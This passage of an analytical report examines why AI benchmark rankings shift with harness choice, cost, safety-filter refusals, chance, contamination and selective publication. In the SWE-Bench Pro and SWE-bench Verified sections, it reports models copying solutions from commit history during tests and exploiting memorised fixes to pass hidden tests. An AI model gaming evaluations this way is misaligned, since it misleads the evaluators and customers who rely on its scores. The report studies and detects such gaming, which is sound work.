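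For example, suppose a model has 100 unrelated skills of equal importance, and each benchmark depends on 80 of them, chosen at random. Two benchmarks would share about 64 skills, so their correlation would be about 64 / 80, or 0.8. With three such benchmarks, the first component would explain 87% of the variance, as in the first example. Real tests do overlap like this. Repairing the online shop's tax calculation, described earlier, needed coding, reasoning and tool use at once.

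A general score is also hard to interpret as an amount of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. An increase in IQ from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same improvement as an increase from 85 to 100.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general component, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". If it is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. If it is contingent, the abilities are separate and each must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

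Epoch AI sees "Claudiness" as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers also spend large sums on training tasks for particular industries, which is somewhat stronger evidence because they would have less need to do so if skills transferred freely. But developers might buy those tasks and still benefit from transfer.

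One way to find out would be to test models on unusual tasks they had not trained on and see whether their scores followed the general component. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't know what the training data contained. A developer could test this more directly with the kind of training experiment suggested earlier for AutomationBench.

If benchmark scores share a general component only because companies invest in many abilities at once, forecasters can use one score to track those abilities only while that investment continues. If companies stopped training models in a dangerous skill, or deliberately suppressed it, the general score could keep rising while that skill did not improve.

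## How test conditions and chance change the ranking

The best models are so close that changing how a tester runs them can change which one comes first. The software around the model, the effort setting and the treatment of safety filters all affect its score. On a test with few tasks, luck can also decide the winner.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 abstract games without instructions, according to EconoTimes. The model has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, first had about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. A model's score depends on which levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with the baseline, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model solved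 60% of the games.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and between turns the model keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses two features of OpenAI's API. One preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and the other, called compaction, shortens a long conversation so that the model can still use its earlier work.

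| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than its best result in the standard harness. Raising effort from low to max added 45 points in the standard harness but less than one point in the adapter.

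OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% once the company turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. With both settings on, Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens.

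Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the right comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement.

Anthropic's models also benefit from a better harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but it cleared every level in a harness built by NVIDIA, according to TNW. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 in another harness that let the model search a log of the game and write and run its own scripts. These results don't prove that Opus 5 is as good as Astra. Astra's adapter gave it better memory but no such tools, and the Opus 5 runs may have used the public games rather than those behind Astra's official scores. Still, Astra's 32-point lead over Opus 5 in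 the standard harness would probably shrink a lot if both models had the best available harness.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The standard harness puts all models under the same conditions, but it also rewards writing good notes. Astra was unusually good at this, recording objects, rules and planned moves in its own compact shorthand. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings from its products, because its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning available. This is a good argument for anyone choosing a product, as long as rival models also run with their makers' preferred settings.

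### Effort and cost

Models can rank differently at equal cost than at their top settings. Artificial Analysis published these results for its Intelligence Index on 27 October:

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

Opus 5.5 led this index by one point in October with no limit on spending, but GPT-6.1 Sol was about 20 points ahead when spending was limited to a little over a dollar per task. Opus 5.5 was therefore a poor choice for anyone with a small budget and many tasks.

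The November releases widened the range of costs. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 65, but each task costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of Astra's cost, which would be roughly 94 cents per task. Fable 5.2 therefore scores eight points higher than Sol at about 28 times the cost.

Prices per token don't fully explain this difference. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much. The rest of the gap between Fable and Sol must come mainly from how many tokens each model uses. Higher token use can outweigh a price cut. Anthropic cut Fable 5.1's price for rereading stored input by 75%, but at max effort the model still cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it generated about 1.7 times as many output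 tokens, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 1 September.

The last few points on the index can be especially expensive. On the version in use at the time, Fable 5.1 scored 65 at its second-highest setting, which cost $2.72 per task. At max it scored 66 and cost $3.76 per task, 38% more.

Testers can compare many models and settings at once by plotting score against cost and marking the Pareto frontier, the results that no cheaper model equals or beats. In mid-November, OpenAI's models made up most of the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, with a few from Anthropic and Meta. On GDPx, Kan and colleagues found only OpenAI's models on the frontier, apart from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at the cheapest end. OpenAI therefore has a better claim to lead at a given cost than to lead outright.

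Companies set their own prices, which weakens comparisons based on cost per task. A price cut can move a model onto the frontier without making it better, and a company can choose to sell at a loss. Cost per task is very useful to customers, but it is a weaker guide to which company has built the most capable model.

A ranking at equal cost also depends on whether the money buys one attempt or several. Suppose a cheap model has a 30% chance of solving a problem and an expensive one has a 60% chance but costs five times as much. Five independent attempts by the cheap model would include at least one success 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). This only helps if someone can tell which attempt worked, as with code that has to pass a test. In practice the gain would usually be smaller, since a model that makes a mistake on a problem is likely to repeat it.

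### Safety filters

Fable is the public version of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, with added classifiers, programs that screen each request for dangerous content, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. Most of Anthropic's own applications send the requests that Fable 5.2's classifiers flag to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Developers who use the programming interface have to set up this fallback themselves. When testers used Fable 5 through that interface in June, they got a refusal for any flagged request unless they had turned the fallback on.

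Artificial Analysis (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that fallback happens in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. But the rate depends heavily on the subject of the test:

| Model | Test | How often the filters intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | GDPval-AA, office work | 2% of tasks |
| Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
| Fable 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of tasks |
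| Fable 5 | Agents' Last Exam, long tasks in many fields | About 35% of tasks |
| Fable 5.1 | AutomationBench, business workflows | 40% of tasks |
| Fable 5.1 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 4% of output tokens |

The GDPval-AA figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026). The last row isn't comparable with the others because it counts text instead of tasks.

When another model answers the flagged requests, the main model's score changes by

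share of tasks flagged × (main model's success rate on them − fallback model's success rate on them)

If the filters flagged 8% of tasks, and the main model would succeed on 60% of those and its replacement on 40%, using the replacement would lower the score by 1.6 points. Counting each refusal as a failure would lower it by 8% × 60%, or 4.8 points. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by three points on the Artificial Analysis index, so the choice between these two rules could decide which model comes first.

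*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes results from the testing firm Vals AI in which counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered the model's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the same change lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from 2nd to 94th.

The filters sometimes make little difference, even in science. In Anthropic's own results for Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference of about half a task on a 70-task test.

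Testers disagree about whether a refusal should lower a model's score, which is why GDPx has two leaderboards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without the filters belongs to a version the public can't get. But Kan and colleagues call lowering scores for refusals unfair if the aim is to measure intelligence. Scores that include refusals can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's biology filter after launch to block fewer harmless requests, which could change the model's results without changing its name.

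Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. Refusals should count when comparing public models, and so should the fallback model's answers if customers would receive them. Someone studying the dangers of AI needs the Mythos score, because a filter restricts access to an ability without removing it. Anthropic's results table for Fable 5.2 uses Mythos 5.2 scores in the cybersecurity and protein design rows, so those rows don't describe what a Fable customer gets.

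Access rules can also keep a model off a leaderboard. Anthropic required every Fable 5 user to let it store prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize didn't want Anthropic to store its private questions, so it declined to run its official tests on the model.

### Few tasks and many runs

Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of technical jobs in a terminal, has only 66 tasks. In September, Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 52.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, both at max effort. The standard error of Astra's score, from the formula in the first section, is

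√(0.591 × 0.409 / 66) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percentage points. Fable's is almost the same. If the two results are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 8.6 points, so the 7-point gap is only 0.8 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time.

Artificial Analysis ran every task three times, which gives 198 attempts per model. These attempts are less informative than 198 different tasks would be. A score contains two kinds of luck: whether the model happens to succeed on a particular attempt, and whether the test happens to contain tasks that suit it. More runs reduce only the first kind. If the test has n tasks and the model tries each one k times, the variance of its score is

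(V + W / k) / n

V is how much the model's chance of success varies from task to task, and W is the average variance of a single attempt. As k grows, W / k shrinks towards zero, but V / n stays the same.

For example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on 60% of all terminal jobs and a 15% chance on the rest. Its true success rate is 60%, V is 0.135 and W is 0.105.

| Test | Standard error |
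|---|---|
| 66 tasks, one run each | 6.0 points |
| 66 tasks, three runs each | 5.1 points |
| 66 tasks, unlimited runs | 4.5 points |
| 198 tasks, one run each | 3.5 points |

Unlimited runs would show exactly how good the model is at these 66 jobs. But people use the score to judge how well a model does technical work in general, and a different set of jobs might favour another model.

Comparing two models task by task can get more out of the same test. Suppose each model ran once, and Astra completed 39 jobs and Fable 5.1 completed 34, which is close to their real scores. These totals could come from very different results:

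| | Mostly the same jobs | Mostly different jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 33 | 20 |
| Only Astra succeeds | 6 | 19 |
| Only Fable succeeds | 1 | 14 |
| Both fail | 26 | 13 |

Only the jobs on which the models differ help to show which one is better. In the first case, they differ on seven jobs, and Astra wins six. Equally good models would split seven jobs at least that unevenly about one time in eight. In the second case, they differ on 33 jobs, and Astra wins 19 to 14. Equally good models would split 33 jobs at least that unevenly nearly half the time. Astra leads by five jobs in both cases, but the first is much better evidence that it is the stronger model.

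Real results usually fall between these two cases, but readers can't tell where from the total scores. That is a good reason for testers to publish the result of every task.

Luck has a larger effect when many models compete, because the winner was often lucky. If five equally good models each had a standard error of 6 points, and their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 7 points above their true level. A new leader's score is therefore likely to drop on a repeat of the test with new tasks.

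According to TNW, OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the saved version of the model, the harness and the run. Many of the leads in the earlier sections are no larger than this variation.

### What a fair comparison needs

A tester can keep some of these conditions the same for every model and has to report the rest:

- Every model should get the same tasks and the same grading. In Anthropic's results table, each company's score on one cybersecurity test comes from a different set of tasks, so that row can't rank them.
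- Every model should run either in one shared harness or in its own maker's harness. A comparison that mixes the two is misleading.
- The report should give scores at several effort settings, with the cost and time per task. Anthropic's table lists 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0 at its second-highest setting, next to 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. The labels at least warn readers that the settings differ.
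- It should state how many tasks a filter blocked, which model answered instead, and what the score would be if refusals counted as failures.
- It should include the result of every attempt at every task, the exact model version and the date.

A single test can't use both a shared harness and each company's own, but Artificial Analysis covers both with two indices. It runs the agent tests in its Intelligence Index mostly in a neutral harness, and those in its Coding Agent Index in products such as Codex and Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on both indices in September. Of the conditions discussed here, cost separated them most clearly. Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable on the Intelligence Index, and that it was also cheaper on the Coding Agent Index, but by less.

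## Contamination, tuning to tests and selective reporting

Even a carefully run test gives a misleading result if a model was trained on the questions. Many public benchmarks have this problem to some degree, and it could easily have changed the order of models with close scores. But it doesn't explain why different models lead different tests, because no single model leads all the tests with secret questions either.

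### Four ways a score can mislead

- **Questions or answers in the training data.** Companies train their models on much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks and their solutions.
- **Training on near-copies.** A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a test without using the test itself.
- **Answers found during the test.** An agent with web access or a project's files may come across the solution and copy it.
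- **Selective publication.** A company can run many tests, or many versions of a model, and publish only the best results.

Near-copies of test questions are the hardest to judge, because models also acquire real skills by practising similar tasks. Training on near-copies can raise scores a lot. In 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded benchmark questions, and it scored about as well as the far larger GPT-4. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* found that 38% of the benchmarks it reviewed reuse existing benchmarks or exams, so a test's questions can also reach a model's training data from another source.

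The effect on a score is simple to calculate. If a model has seen a share f of the questions, and this raises its success rate on them by g, its score rises by

f × g

If a model's training data included 10% of a test's questions, and this raised its success rate on them from 50% to 90%, its overall score would rise by 4 points. Many leads in the earlier sections are smaller than that, but such a gain changes the ranking only if a rival gained less.

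### How to detect contamination

The oldest method of detecting contamination is to search the training data for text from the test, such as any run of 13 words that appears in both. Only the developer can do this, since companies keep their training data secret. The search misses reworded and translated questions, and a match doesn't show that the model learned anything from it.

Outsiders can check for inflated scores by writing new problems similar to those in a public test. GSM8K is a public set of school arithmetic problems that developers used for years to show progress in reasoning. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI had people write roughly 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The new problems matched the old ones in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the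 new problems, and nearly all the models in a few families did worse. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score on the parallel test, which suggests that they had partly memorised the problems. But the relationship was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation is probably not the whole explanation. A parallel test also can't detect every kind of preparation, since a model trained on a million similar arithmetic problems would do well on both sets.

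In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed getting around this by giving every model the same extra training on the type of task before testing it. Newer models had looked better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, but most of that advantage disappeared after the extra training. Hardt, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. This fix is hard to apply to the leading models because outsiders can't freely retrain them.

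Another method compares a model's results on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. In 2024, Jain, Han and colleagues found that one of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on programming problems published after August 2023 than on earlier ones. A drop like this may be a sign of contamination, but newer questions may also be harder.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a new set, built from flaws of the previous three months, Astra scored 39%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Exposure to the older flaws could explain part of the drop, and so could harder targets. Astra stayed well ahead of Sol on both sets, so their order doesn't seem to depend on contamination. OpenAI gives no results for other companies' models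 on the new set.

A memorisation filter checks a model's answers for signs of copying, such as an unusual comment that also appears in the official solution. The tester removes the flagged questions and recalculates the scores. Filters miss answers in which the model reproduces a memorised idea in different words.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard coding benchmark in release announcements. It has 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark.

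In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention. In one task, a correct repair failed unless it included a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests loaded by name. Other tests checked for repairs to additional faults that the agent hadn't been told about.

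OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, gave details of both the problem and its solution.

Memorising the original fix helps a model especially when the tests are faulty, because the fix also covers the unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the approximate version in which the software's developers had added this parameter, 4.1 or 4.2, and a guess that the hidden tests would check for the new behaviour.

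This is strong evidence that all three companies' models had seen some of the solutions. It doesn't show which company gained the most, because OpenAI gives examples instead of a rate for each model. OpenAI had something to gain by abandoning the benchmark, since Anthropic held the record of 80.9%. But OpenAI's evidence included its own models, and other evaluators found problems too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

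Some bad work also passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed changes that had passed and would have rejected many of them. FrontierCode, described earlier, is meant to measure this difference between passing the tests and being good enough to merge.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. OpenAI's own checks had found less memorisation there, and no model could recite a complete solution. By July 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise* because of faults in the tasks. About 30% of the tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

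*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the benchmark gives agents more guidance than they need. Scale AI added a list of requirements to each task so that agents would know what the tests expected, but the lists often include details of the official solution that no test checks.

Some models also found answers during the test. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models copied solutions from the project's commit history, the record of every change to its code. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, says on its blog that models may have retrieved the answers in over half of their apparent successes, but it has a commercial interest in the subject, and the figure is at best a rough guide.

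Copying like this can change a ranking more easily than memorisation can, because a model that searches the history thoroughly gains more than one that doesn't. The tester can prevent it by deleting the history, or check the transcripts for it afterwards.

### Anthropic's checks on Mythos Preview

Anthropic published an unusually detailed contamination analysis in April 2026, in the system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Anthropic checked this gain with a memorisation filter:

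1. A Claude model compares each answer with the official solution and estimates the probability that the model memorised it. It ignores similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
2. A simpler program looks for long comments that match the official solution word for word.
3. If either check flags any attempt by any of the models, the task counts as possibly memorised.
4. Anthropic removes the flagged tasks, recalculates every model's score, and repeats this with stricter and looser thresholds.

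At the main threshold, the filter removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, and Mythos Preview's lead over the older Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The smallest lead was 9.5 points, so memorisation of the kind the filter detects can't explain that lead.

Mythos Preview probably memorised some solutions. When Anthropic added the flagged tasks back, Opus 4.6's success rate fell but Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that this would fit a model that had memorised some of the harder tasks.

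OpenAI's audit supports the same suspicion. If 82 of the 500 tasks have serious faults, 418 remain. A score of 93.9% means about 470 successes, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of the faulty tasks. The faulty tasks weren't all impossible, since o3 sometimes solved tasks in the audited group, and a very good programmer might guess some of the missing requirements. But passing so many is easier to explain if the model had memorized some solutions.

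Anthropic applied the filter only to Claude models, so its results don't show how much of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would remain if the same filter were applied to all three.

Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, in its training data. To test whether memorisation had raised scores, it rewrote 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that memorised answers hadn't helped much. However, the rewritten questions could have been slightly easier, and a model familiar with the original papers might still recognise some of the charts.

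Anthropic asked Mythos Preview the questions from BrowseComp, the test of difficult web searches, without letting it search or reason first. It got 24.0% right. Some of its answers were long enough to include deduction, so Anthropic also counted only the short ones, of which 15.1% were correct. Anthropic considers the second figure the better upper bound on memorisation. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 3.2 points on BrowseComp, so a modest difference in memorisation between the two models could account for the lead.

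On Humanity's Last Exam, where models could search the web, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions. It then had Opus 4.6 read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had found it on such a site.

Anthropic normally reports results on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, but left it out. Many of the images were in its training data, and few of the questions were easy to rewrite. The decision was reasonable, and Anthropic explained it. But readers have to trust the explanation, because they can't tell whether a result was withheld for contamination or for being poor.

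The card also reports a result that memorisation can't easily explain. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its training data ended. Opus 4.6 scored 42.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. Because the contest has only six problems, the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 is too small to show that either is better, but the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is large enough. Two of the three judges were Anthropic models, although the third, from Google, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

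### Private variants on the Arena leaderboard

Arena is a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had ranked near the top of Arena's leaderboard. That ranking belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Arena later ranked the version that people could download about 32nd.

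Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an analysis of about two million Arena comparisons. They found that companies could test several private variants of a model, publish one result and keep the others secret. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. A few companies also received much more data than the rest. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the comparisons, while 83 open-weight models together got about 30%.

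Testing many variants and keeping the best can raise a score through luck alone. If 27 equally good variants each had a standard error of 5 rating points, the highest score would be about 10 points above the true level on average. New votes on the released model would gradually remove this advantage, but not any real improvement gained by choosing the variant that Arena's visitors like best.

Arena data is also useful for training. When Singh and colleagues added a large amount of it to a model's training data, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

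Arena's operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to every company. They argued that the paper's simulation treated the success of a company's best variant as luck, when that variant may really be better than the others. They also pointed out that the training experiment used ArenaHard, not votes on the live website.

The last point is fair, because the experiment doesn't show how far a model would rise on Arena itself. The reply about equal access is weaker, because a large company can afford to build and test 27 variants and a small one usually can't. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the Llama 4 case doesn't depend on their analysis.

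### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. No earlier model had scored more than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed on the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. It later emerged that OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about the arrangement.

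Epoch AI apologised for not being more open and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI also held back the solutions to 50 problems to check whether OpenAI's models did worse on them.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the public model was different from the one announced in December, OpenAI had probably used more computation, and the problem set had changed. In early 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the held-back problems in the hardest tier than on those OpenAI could see, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

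OpenAI's access also can't explain most of the high scores since then, because Claude Fable 5.1 solved most of the problems in the hardest tier and Anthropic isn't known to have had similar access. But the ranking of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would be doubtful if the few problems that only Astra solved were all among those OpenAI had seen.

### Launch claims and outside tests

Companies generally report their scores accurately. Epoch AI compared eight developers' published results on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond with its own, using one leading model from each developer up to 2025. No difference was statistically significant. The published scores averaged 0.7 points higher, with a standard error of about 1 point, so the comparison rules out large exaggerations but not small ones.

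Epoch AI's check can't detect contamination, however. If a model has memorised a question, it will probably answer it correctly no matter who runs the test. The check also covers one test that Epoch AI chose, and doesn't show which other results the companies left out.

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date" when it released the model in September 2026. Its own results table gives limited support. Astra came first in three of the six coding rows:

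| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | Claude Fable 5, 64.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | Claude Fable 5, 53.5% |
| Internal database migration tasks | 63.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 57.8% |
| Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | Claude Opus 5, 68.1 |

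Only one of Astra's leads is larger than about two points, and that one is on OpenAI's private test. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to follow the project's conventions and write "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says the instructions resemble those in its Codex product and weren't optimised for the test, but they could still have raised Astra's score. In the last row, OpenAI had no score for Fable 5.1, the most important rival.

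Outside testers didn't confirm the claim, although it would have been accurate to call Astra one of the two best models. Artificial Analysis found Astra and Fable 5.1 level on its Coding Agent Index, and Epoch AI placed Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. This fits an older pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found in May that most generations of Claude do better on coding tests than their general scores would predict.

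Anthropic called Opus 5.5 "the new leading model." This was true on average in late October, when Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its general index, but Opus 5.5 did not lead in every field.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview led in nearly every comparison for which it had rivals' figures. The size of some leads depended on the test conditions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Mythos Preview scored 82% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.1%, a gap of about 7 points. When Anthropic used a corrected version of the test with a four-hour time limit, the gap grew to almost 17 points. Anthropic published both comparisons and noted that the first mixed results from different harnesses.

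Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* gave a more modest outside estimate. It found that Mythos Preview was a month or two ahead of the usual rate of progress on many good benchmarks, and roughly level with GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. Mythos Preview did best on SWE-Bench Pro, where it was about three months ahead, but Point Estimate warned that memorisation might have helped.

### Private tests and their costs

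Testers can reduce contamination by keeping questions or answers secret. Artificial Analysis tripled the weight of such tests in its Intelligence Index during the autumn of 2026:

| Index version | Introduced | Weight of private tests | Private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 4 September | 40% | AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.3 | By 9 September | 45% | The same, with AutomationBench-AA |
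| 5 | 27 October | 60% | The same, with FrontierCode 2.0 |

The share had been 20% before September. Artificial Analysis gave the prevention of "gaming" as its reason for the first increase.

Private tests are not perfectly secure. In some, only the answers are secret, so a company could pay experts to solve the questions. Testers also have to send the questions to a company's servers to run its model, so they have to trust the company not to keep them. ARC Prize refused to run its official tests on Claude Fable 5 for this reason.

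The main drawback of keeping a test private is that outsiders can't check its questions. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks and tests were public, and a volunteer could criticise SWE-Bench Pro. Only the makers of a private test could find the same faults in it. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* points out that faulty questions can also affect rankings, by promoting weaker models and penalising better ones.

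Artificial Analysis calls a test private if either its tasks or its answers are private. AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, has a private set of questions and a small public set, which Artificial Analysis adjusts so that models get similar results on both. This compromise lets outsiders inspect typical questions. A later model doing much better on the public set than on the private one would be a sign of contamination.

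Some test makers also do business with the companies whose models they test. Scale AI, which made SWE-Bench Pro, and Surge AI, which made GDP.pdf, both sell training data to AI developers. A data company knows what earns a high score on its own test, and could sell similar tasks to a customer without handing over the test. There is no public evidence that either company has done this. But a customer's model might gain an advantage even if nobody intended it, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

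Independent audits would help with both problems. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI has started a benchmark auditing initiative. An auditor could inspect private questions without publishing them and ask test makers to disclose what they sell and to whom. But the main constraint will still be building new tests. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for building meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

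### When contamination can reverse a ranking

If every model has seen the same questions and learned them equally well, all the scores rise and their order stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink. For example, if all the models have memorised a fifth of a test and answer those questions perfectly, a real difference of 10 points on the rest would appear as 8 points on the whole test.

Contamination or tuning to tests can change which of two models ranks higher when the gap between their scores is small and one gained more than the other. One model could gain more because its company trained it later, after the test answers had spread online, or bought practice tasks that its rival didn't.

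| Result | Lead | Could contamination have reversed the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 over Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-bench Verified | 0.2 points | Yes, one memorised task would be enough |
| Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp | 3.2 points | Possibly, since up to 15% of the answers may be memorised |
| Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified | 13.1 points | Very unlikely, given Anthropic's filter |
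| Kimi K3.1 Pro over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 8 points | Possibly, since the tasks are public, but there is no direct evidence |
| Claude Opus 5.5 over GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 | 4 points | Unlikely, since the tasks are private, though chance could explain the lead |

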